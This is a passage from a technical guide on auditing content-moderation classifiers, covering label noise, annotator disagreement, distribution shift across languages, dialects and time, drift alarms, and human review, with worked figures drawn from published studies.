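A classifier that is 95% accurate, scored against labels that are 90% accurate, will have a measured accuracy of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. Anyone who knows the accuracy of the labels can reverse the calculation to recover the classifier's true accuracy, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 95%.

Independence between the classifier's errors and the annotators' is a strong assumption. The classifier probably learned from labels that similar people made under similar guidelines, so it may have picked up their mistakes. The measured accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how far the errors overlap. A classifier that matched all the annotators' labels, including the wrong ones, would be 90% accurate and score 100%.

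#### Why recall suffers most

Labelling errors that hardly affect accuracy can make an estimate of recall much too low. Suppose the service's annotators recognise every violation but wrongly label 1% of innocent messages as violations. The sample of 3,000 unflagged messages contains 6 real misses and 2,994 innocent messages, so the annotators also count about 30 innocent messages as misses. If 36 in 3,000 is scaled up to all unflagged messages, the classifier appears to miss about 11,900 violations a day instead of 2,000. Its apparent recall is 8,000 / (8,000 + 11,900), or about 40%, instead of 80%. The same 1% error rate adds only about one false violation to the sample of 400 flagged messages, so the estimate of precision barely changes.

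If the annotators' error rates are known, a standard correction can recover the true share of violations. Let *q* be the share of the sample that annotators label as violations, *s* the share of real violations that they recognise, *e* the share of innocent messages that they mislabel, and *t* the true share. Then *q* = *st* + *e*(1 − *t*), which gives

t = (q − e) / (s − e)

With *q* = 1.2%, *e* = 1% and *s* = 100%, the result is 0.2%, as it should be.

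This correction is sensitive to small errors in *e* because it subtracts two numbers of nearly the same size. If the service estimates *e* as 0.8%, the corrected recall is 67%, but if it estimates 1.2%, the corrected recall is 100%. Measuring *e* to within 0.2 percentage points would take labels on about 9,500 messages known to be innocent. Even if the service knew *e* exactly, the sampling error in the count of 36 would leave recall between about 55% and 100%.

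The correction also assumes that annotators are as accurate on the audit messages as they were on the texts used to measure their errors. They may be more careful when they know someone is testing them. They also probably overlook some violations more often than others. If they overlooked 10% of the violations that the classifier caught and 10% of those that it missed, estimated recall would still be 80%. But the violations that a classifier misses tend to be subtle, so people are more likely to overlook them too. If annotators overlook 5% of the caught violations and 40% of the missed ones, the estimate is 7,600 / (7,600 + 1,200), or 86%.

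Removing errors is usually better than correcting for them afterwards. The service could ask two more annotators to label the 36 reported misses and keep those that at least one of them confirms, which takes 72 extra labels. If each new annotator independently mislabels 1% of innocent messages, fewer than one of the 30 false misses will remain on average. But these 30 messages probably confused the first annotator for a reason, such as sarcasm or a quotation. If each new annotator repeats the mistake 20% of the time, about 11 remain and the apparent recall is still only 59%. Those messages need an expert or the surrounding conversation. The service should also recheck a random sample of the messages that the first annotator passed, because rechecking only the reported misses can't reveal violations that the annotator overlooked.

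### Disagreement that is not error

All of this assumes that each message has a right answer. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets is a gross oversimplification. It traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. For a moderation service, it helps to separate three situations, because each has a different remedy.

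Some texts are ambiguous. "I'm going to kill you" could be a threat or a joke between friends, and the annotator may see only that one line. More of the conversation will often show which it is.

Sometimes the text is clear but the guidelines are vague. If they prohibit "glorifying violence", annotators have to guess whether that covers an admiring comment about a battle scene in a film. The service can fix this by deciding whether such comments count and adding the answer to the guidelines.

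Finally, annotators can understand both the text and the rule and still disagree, because applying the rule requires a value judgement. If it prohibits "hateful" messages, two people may sincerely differ over whether a joke about an ethnic group is hateful. More context or greater care from annotators won't resolve the disagreement.

#### Annotators' attitudes

Such differences are related to annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then asked about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, rated these five posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who considered hate speech more harmful rated them as more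 racist (0.53).

Five posts are a narrow basis, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. The associations for anti-Black posts were in the same direction. Conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive and racist, although the corresponding correlations in the first study were below 0.1. Annotators' race did not significantly affect how they rated African American English, so recruiting a racially mixed group would not necessarily have balanced the labels.

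Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of annotators low on it. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and they describe the comparison as a pilot. If the difference is real, the API would look better in an audit with annotators high on the scale than in one with annotators low on it.

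#### Experts and the crowd

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected an unusually large number of labels per text. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers discarded the labels from 19 people for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A judgement counted as "unsafe" if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems. Among the remaining 104 people, about 60% of judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

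In-house safety experts, who also write rating guidelines, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. On 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore be 66% accurate against the crowd's majority labels. These conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary messages. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate sincere differences from carelessness or badly designed questions.

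#### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from not deciding what to ask annotators. In descriptive labelling, annotators say what they personally think and their answers are treated as a survey, so disagreement is a finding. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

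They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators:

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

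The short definition did not reduce disagreement, and annotators who received it seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but there is no reason to think that they changed anyone's values. Those annotators were instead judging whether each text met the guidelines. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but it does not measure whether the guidelines define the categories well.

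### Scoring a classifier against everyone

Most test sets reduce several opinions to one label by majority vote. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculates how a classifier's scores change if every annotator's stable opinion counts instead. A stable opinion, which the paper calls a primary label, is the answer a person would give most often if asked about the same text many times. Any other answer from that person is a slip or a passing change of mind.

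They estimated the frequency of such slips from cases in which the same person had labelled the same text twice. If each answer departs from the primary label with probability *p*, two answers differ when exactly one of them does. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On one group of contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.18. Gordon and colleagues then remove the expected slips from the vote. If *v* is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, the share whose primary label is "toxic" is

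v* = (v − p) / (1 − 2p)

Adjusting for expected labeling errors turns a 6–4 vote into about 65% to 35%. The adjustment increases the majority's share, and it removes the minority entirely when there are no more minority votes than expected errors.

They applied this to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each labelled by 4 to 10 people, using about 100,000 repeated labels. The table compares a real classifier with an imaginary one that always predicts the majority's answer and so would score 1.0 on every measure in an ordinary test. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

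| | Real classifier, against majority labels | Real classifier, against everyone's primary labels | Perfect majority predictor, against everyone's primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

A classifier that gives one answer per comment cannot match every annotator when annotators disagree. The perfect majority predictor's recall of 0.494 means that about half of all stable "toxic" judgements were about comments that most annotators considered harmless. The real classifier's recall is practically the same, so engineers could hardly raise it without also removing comments that most people find acceptable. Disagreement alone does not explain the classifier's low precision, since the majority predictor's precision is far higher.

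The adjusted figures are rough. The majority predictor's recall was 0.623 when Gordon and colleagues estimated the slips by a different method, and 0.413 with no adjustment for slips. In a check on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, the adjustment closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap between ordinary labels and the best available estimate of primary labels. But the contrast with less contested tasks is clear, since a perfect majority predictor kept an accuracy of 99.7% at choosing the right meaning of a word and 91.1% at recognising objects in pictures.

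### Whose answer should count

Suppose 100 people judge one message. Ten belong to the group that the message mocks, and nine of them call it a violation. Of the other 90, 31 do. There are at least four ways to turn these answers into a reference:

| Reference | Result for this message |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Within the rules, by 60 to 40 |
| Soft label | 0.40 |
| Results by group | 90% of the mocked group and 34% of the others call it a violation |
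| Authority | Whatever the written rule requires |

Majority voting removes many careless errors. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. Voting also gives each message a single label, which precision and recall require. But it treats a 60 to 40 split like a unanimous vote, and it can consistently overrule a small group on messages about that group. Sap and colleagues consider majority labels inadequate for toxicity for similar reasons.

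A soft label records how annotators split. Developers can train a classifier to output 0.40 for this message and score it by how close its output is to that number. The outputs show which messages are contested, and a service might send those to a person. Gordon and colleagues object that the service still has to publish or remove the message. A classifier could predict every split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. Soft labels also include annotators' mistakes unless someone removes them first.

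Reporting results by group shows whose view the classifier reproduces, which both majority votes and soft labels hide. This requires many annotators, because with only ten from the mocked group, a result of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to nearly 100%. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Views also differ within groups, and Sap and colleagues found that annotators' attitudes can matter where their race does not.

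Some researchers train models to predict each annotator's answers separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that such models make larger errors on annotators who disagree more with the others. The researchers had also expected larger errors on annotators who supplied less training data, but the amount of data had no significant effect. The models are therefore least reliable for the annotators whose views a majority vote already discards.

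One argument for letting an authority define the labels is that a moderation service must apply its rules to everyone alike. Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive labels for this purpose, as does *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Written guidelines also let outsiders see and criticise the rule, whereas the views behind a majority vote stay hidden. But no guidelines cover every message, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. Whoever writes the rule may also ignore the people it affects.

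The authority's label is the right reference for the invented service's claim, because that claim is about recall and false positives under the service's rules. A user's dislike of a rule isn't evidence that the classifier misapplied it. A recall of 80% on this basis doesn't measure whether users find the decisions acceptable, and the service would need a separate survey with descriptive labels to find that out. It should also report how many audit messages the guidelines didn't settle. If 4 of the 6 misses in its sample were judgement calls, recall could be 80% or 92% depending on how the adjudicator decided them.

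### More texts or more annotators per text

A service that can pay for 3,000 labels could have one person label each of 3,000 texts or ten people label each of 300. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulating two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another with added noise. They then checked how many labels it took to show reliably that the first was better. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten annotators per text.

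The best way to split a labeling budget between more texts and more annotators per text depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more texts help more when testing whether a model matches the majority, while more annotators per text help more when testing whether it captures the range of opinion. The budget needed also varies widely between datasets. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest sufficient budget was 200 labels in one case, with one per text, and 20,000 in another, with 50 per text.

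These simulations treated every label as independent, although one annotator usually labels many texts and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The number of labels needed to compare two models' accuracy or recall rose from 500 to 2,500 on social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. One annotator per comment was still best for both measures, but comparing accuracy on the DICES conversations took 5,000 labels, with 40 per conversation.

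None of these studies estimated the recall of a single classifier when violations are rare. For the invented service, collecting ten labels on each of 300 unflagged messages would be a poor choice, because a sample that small has about a 55% chance of containing no missed violations. A better use of the money would be to collect one label on each of 3,000 unflagged messages, then further labels only for the reported misses and a random sample of the rest. Jigsaw similarly collected more labels for comments on which annotators were divided.

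### Language models as annotators

Many teams now give some of the labelling to language models, which can read the same guidelines as human labellers and cost much less. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-documented example. The researchers sorted all 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology into six overlapping topics. One researcher and two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2, independently labelled every paper from its title and abstract, using the same instructions.

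The models matched the researcher on 92.2% and 90.5% of the individual decisions. Kappa varied much more, from 0.89 for Claude on fairness and bias to 0.51 for Nova on machine ethics and safety. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower values to overlapping topics. For example, a paper on how attacks weaken a model's safety could belong under safety, robustness or both. If so, the problem is a vague rule, which a better model wouldn't fix.

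All three annotators agreed on 87 papers. The researcher reviewed the other 57 and decided their final labels, but nobody rechecked the 87. This saves work and is reasonable for a survey of research trends, where a few wrong labels would change little, but any errors that all three annotators made stayed in the data. Agreement between the two models adds little reassurance because models can make the same mistakes. The final labels also aren't independent of the first round, since the researcher labeled papers in both.

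In an audit, the same shortcut would overstate the classifier's recall. Suppose the invented service has a language model label all unflagged messages and asks people to check only those the model labels as violations. The model detects 1,200 of the 2,000 missed violations. The other 800 use coded language that neither system detects, so no person reads them. Even if the human checkers make no mistakes, the service will calculate a recall of 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,200), or 87%. To discover the 800, people have to label a random sample of the messages on which the classifier and the model agree.

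A language model is also a poor substitute for a varied group of annotators. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites several studies in which models often failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, especially on tasks that require emotional intelligence or understanding context. If one model labels the same text a hundred times, the variation among the labels reflects randomness in its output rather than the range of opinion among the people who use the service.

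## Whether audit results hold for other groups, languages and times

Even an audit with a large enough sample and perfect labels describes only the population it sampled. If the invented service samples its messages in March and measures a recall of 80%, that figure is an average over March's violations. If April's violations are harder to recognise, recall would fall even though the classifier had not changed.

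Researchers call a difference between the texts in a test and the texts a classifier now receives a distribution shift. Three things can change:

- Prevalence. When a spam campaign ends, for example, violations might fall from 1% of messages to 0.1%.
- The kinds of text. The service might add a chat for gamers, who write "kill" all day without threatening anyone.
- What counts as a violation. The same text then needs a different label, because the service has rewritten a rule or because a word has changed its meaning. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", which used to mean ham and became a political insult.

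### When violations become rarer

By the formula for precision given earlier, a change in prevalence alone has a large effect, even though recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 0.40%:

| Prevalence | Violations flagged per day | Innocent messages flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 3,838 | 91% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 4,036 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 4,040 | 2% |

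The number of wrong flags barely changes, because at least 95% of messages are innocent in every row. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the number of violations. A moderator who found that one in three flagged messages was innocent at 1% prevalence would find that about five in six were innocent at 0.1%.

In practice, prevalence rarely changes alone. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 violations come from one spam campaign, and the classifier catches 85% of those but only 35% of the other 1,000. It then catches 8,000 in total, for an overall recall of 80%. When the campaign ends, prevalence falls to 0.1%, recall to 35% and precision to 8%. An audit that reported only overall recall would not have revealed this risk.

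### A representative day on Twitter

Random posts contain few violations, so researchers often build test sets by searching for suspicious keywords. As a result, most published test sets are not random samples of what a platform receives. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, measured how much this matters for hate speech. They took all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where Twitter is mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

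Three annotators labelled each of these 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed detailed guidelines and had practised until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets that did not attack a group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

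Tonneau and colleagues then ran public hate-speech models, Perspective API and two small general-purpose language models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the prevalence. Across all models and places, the average was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. The table gives some results for whichever model did best on the representative tweets:

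| Language or country | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Representative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 97.2% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | not covered | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| India | 61.9% | not tested | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 65.7% | not tested | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | not tested | 9.1% |

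The gap between performance on test sets and on real streams is wide almost everywhere, and Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap for Nigerian tweets in *NAIJAHATE*. Part of the gap arises because hateful text is rarer in real streams. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 94% on a set that is half hateful, but 10% on a stream that is 0.7% hateful, even though its recall and false-positive rate are the same on both. Prevalence also complicates comparisons between places. Hate is more prevalent in the Indian data than in the Kenyan data, so a classifier that ranks text equally well in both countries scores higher in India.

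Prevalence alone can't explain other findings. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets were offensive but not hateful, so the models often failed to separate rudeness from hate. Political hate speech was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. Models did better where the datasets covered the targets that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 languages and countries). The amount of labelled data had no significant effect. For example, English had 590,142 labelled texts and a best score of 10.1%, while French had 18,071 and 37.7%.

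Individual scores are uncertain because hateful tweets are rare even in samples of 20,000. The Kenyan sample contained only 31, and the 95% interval for Arabic runs from about 5% to 16%. The study covers one platform on one day. Platforms' private models may do better than public ones. The two language models had only 8 billion parameters each, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

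### Languages with little training data

Prevalence doesn't affect comparisons in which the same texts appear in two languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests and had native speakers check them. They then tested guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests to a language model, on versions in English and ten African languages. In the African languages, nearly half of the models had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 53.1% or less. Models that recognised unsafe requests more reliably often had a larger gap between English and the other languages, so a better score in English may not mean a smaller gap.

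A comparison of error rates between languages also has to include both false positives and false negatives. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that if an audit reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will wrongly flag almost nobody who writes in it.

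### Dialect

An average for "English" can hide the same problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words whether it was in African American English or what they call White-aligned English.

| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Tweets wrongly classed as offensive or abusive |
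|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The last column gives the share of tweets not labelled "offensive" (or "abusive", in the larger set) that the classifier put in that category. In the smaller set, accuracy was higher for African American English, probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier had learned to predict that label. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for people writing in African American English.

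The labels may also have been biased. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. The average rating of how offensive tweets in African American English could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original annotators misread such tweets, the classifier's wrong flags on them count as correct, and the true false-positive rate is higher than 46.3%.

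These were small networks of an older design, but later studies suggest that other classifiers have the same problem. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) substantially reduced false positives by training a classifier to ignore signs of dialect, with little loss of performance. However, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as Standard American English. This is weaker evidence than a false-positive rate, because average scores don't show how many harmless texts cross a threshold.

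### People writing in a second language

Teachers and universities use AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all the essays, but on average the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

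Liang and colleagues suggest that the cause is low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict a text's words. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their texts more predictable. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. These tests support the explanation, but the rewritten essays were partly AI-generated, so flagging them wasn't clearly a mistake.

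Later tests had more mixed results. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable than those by native writers, probably because Czech grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes. None of the three kinds of detector tested was systematically biased against the non-native group. But the commercial detector flagged 23.1% of Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with predictability, so the cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

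Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing by a native speaker raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study includes no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't measure a gap between the groups, but it shows that results for one detector are weak evidence about another.

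The size of the gap may also depend on text length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions a statement by the detection company Turnitin that its false-positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. The paper also notes anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. An audit that groups writers only by native language would not show whether this happens.

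### Change over time

Models often perform worse on texts further in time from their training data. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) measures this decline as the average performance lost per time step between training and test data. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found that the decline grew roughly linearly from year to year, more clearly for some tasks than for others. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies that found sharp drops in hate speech detection performance on posts far from the training period.

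A falling score doesn't always mean that a classifier has become worse at its task. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, although its training data extended beyond the last of these posts. F1, like precision, depends on prevalence, and one small model's published scores suggest how prevalence changed. That model detected no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its F1 on harmless posts was 2*q* / (1 + *q*), where *q* is the share of harmless posts. That score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 30%.

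Given those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply a recall of about 80% in both years and a false-positive rate that rose from about 30% to 36%. The change in prevalence alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64. The rest of the decline could be chance, because the dataset has only about 3,000 posts across all six years.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced words in 341 sentences with newly coined words that meant the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their answers more than 10% of the time. They then compared the models' rankings on the yearly Reddit posts with their rankings on four standard benchmarks. The correlations were slightly negative, and none of the 90% confidence intervals extended above 0.24, so a high rank on those benchmarks predicted performance on the yearly posts weakly at best.

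### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can respond differently to a new population. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the usual test set, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

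*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that many different models fit the training data equally well. The usual test doesn't reveal their differences because it contains the same kinds of text as the training data. The random numbers used at the start of training can affect which model a team gets.

In moderation, a classifier's decisions can change even when the population does not. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained toxicity classifiers with different random seeds and similar average accuracy. For about 30% of texts, the decision depended on the seed, including some texts on which human annotators had agreed unanimously. A service that retrains its classifier on the same data and gets the same accuracy may therefore make different decisions about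 many of its users.

### Reweighting an old audit

If the mixture of texts has changed in a known way, the service may not need new labels. It can give more weight to audited messages of a kind that has become more common. Each message *x* gets the weight

w(x) = share of texts like x in the new population / share of texts like x in the old population

For a random sample from the old population, the estimate of recall in the new one is then

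new recall = Σ wᵢyᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if message *i* is a violation and 0 if not, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if not. Replacing *y*ᵢ with 1 − *y*ᵢ gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose 80% of the service's messages are public posts and 20% are chat messages, with violations equally common in both. The classifier catches 85% of the violations in posts and 60% of those in chat, so its overall recall is 80%. If chat grows to 60% of messages, each post gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each chat message a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Recall falls to 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%, below the promised 75%. With 245 violations in the sample, the margin of error also grows from 5 points to about 8.5, because the 49 violations in chat now carry most of the weight.

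The formula is valid only under two conditions:

1. Every kind of text in the new population also appears in the old sample. Otherwise there is nothing to give more weight to.
2. Labels depend on the text in the same way in both populations, so a given message has the same chance of being a violation. A new rule or a new meaning of "gammon" breaks this condition.

If the service launches in a sixth language, March's audit contains no messages in that language, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. If the new language accounts for 10% of all violations and recall in the others stays at 80%, overall recall could be from 72% to 82%, depending on recall in the new language. The service would also need labels to confirm the 10% figure.

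To get around this, the service could define kinds of text more broadly, for example as "short messages about football" in any language, so that the old sample seems to cover the new population. The calculation would then assume that such a message is as likely to be a violation in the new language as in the old ones, and that the classifier is as likely to catch it. The service can test those assumptions only with labels in the new language, and with enough labels it could measure its error rates directly. Liang and colleagues' results show how badly a broad definition can fail. Someone who treated all their texts as "student essays in English" would have used the American essays to predict a false-positive rate of about 5% for the TOEFL essays, but the actual rate was 61%.

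### What drift alarms can detect

Labels cost money, so many teams monitor what they can measure without them, such as the number of flags, the distribution of scores, the mix of languages, or how often new words appear. A drift alarm compares these figures with those from a reference period. It can quickly reveal a new language or a broken data feed, but it can also go off for harmless reasons. The service's 12,000 daily flags typically vary by about 110 through chance alone, so a 3% rise, or about 360 flags, would be statistically clear even if a football match were its only cause.

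Alarms are much worse at showing whether errors have increased. The table below compares two scenarios. In the first, violations become half as common. In the second, they stay as common as before, but half of those the classifier used to catch now use a slang word it doesn't know.

| Per day | Half as many violations | Half the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Messages flagged | 8,020 | 8,000 |
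| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The number of flags and the precision are practically the same in both cases, so even checking every flagged message wouldn't distinguish them. People who adapt to the classifier, for instance by spelling a banned word differently, also change the population in this way.

A change in the rules may not trigger an alarm, because the texts and the classifier's scores stay the same. If the service bans an insult that appears in 3,000 messages a day, none of which the classifier flags, the number of daily violations rises from 10,000 to 13,000 and recall drops to 62%.

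Labeling a small random sample of unflagged messages every day fills part of this gap. If people label 100 a day, they will find about 6 missed violations a month at 80% recall and about 18 at 40%. An alarm set at 13 a month would go off by mistake in about 1% of months, and would detect a fall to 40% recall within a month about 91% of the time. It would detect a fall to 70% only 13% of the time, so daily sampling can't replace a full audit.

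### When an audit expires

The service needs a new audit when it changes its rules, enters a new market, adds a feature that brings in different texts, or gets an alarm it can't explain. It also needs audits at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have happened, because some changes can't be detected from unlabelled data.

An audit also stops being valid when the classifier changes, even if the messages stay the same. The audit measured the decisions of one model at one threshold with one version of the surrounding software. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as in Zeynalov and Mammadli's spam test. A retrained model can have the same average accuracy but make different mistakes.

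Serving software, the programs that prepare each text and run the model, can matter just as much. It may cut long messages at a different point or round numbers differently. One of Al Ali and colleagues' detectors correctly passed 71.6% of a set of essays by Czech schoolchildren, but only 42.4% after the researchers replaced a special space character in the essays with an ordinary space. A software update that standardized spaces could therefore have doubled the detector's false-positive rate without any change to the model.

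Customers who rent a classifier may not know when it has changed. Hartmann and colleagues could record a model date for only two of the five commercial services they audited. To check for changes, a customer can send the same few hundred texts every day and compare the scores. A clear change in the scores would mean that the supplier has altered something, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the classifier had become better or worse.

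If the rules and the messages stay the same, the service can reuse the old audit's labels after a change of model by running the new model on the labelled messages and recalculating the error rates. But it chose the sample based on the old model's decisions, so each of the 3,000 unflagged messages in the sample represents about 329 others. If the new model wrongly flags 3 of them, the estimate is about 990 wrong flags a day, with a 95% interval from about 200 to 2,900. To narrow that range, the service has to label a fresh sample of messages that only the new model flags.

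## Human review of individual decisions while the classifier runs

An audit estimates error rates but doesn't restore wrongly removed messages. The invented service wrongly flags 4,000 messages a day, and the people who wrote them want a prompt correction, which live review is supposed to provide. Services also use its results as evidence of how well a classifier works. This is risky because a review process can correct thousands of mistakes and still give a badly wrong estimate of the error rate.

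### From a flag to a verdict

A message can reach a reviewer because the classifier flagged it, its author appealed or another user reported it. Most messages never reach a reviewer. Large platforms are also handing much of the review to AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report in which Meta said AI did half of its content review. Meta (2026) says people will still make the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

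The information shown to reviewers limits which errors they can correct. Without the surrounding conversation, even an experienced reviewer can't decide how to classify an ambiguous message. Reviewers may also see the classifier's score, its proposed decision or the words that an attribution method ranked highest.

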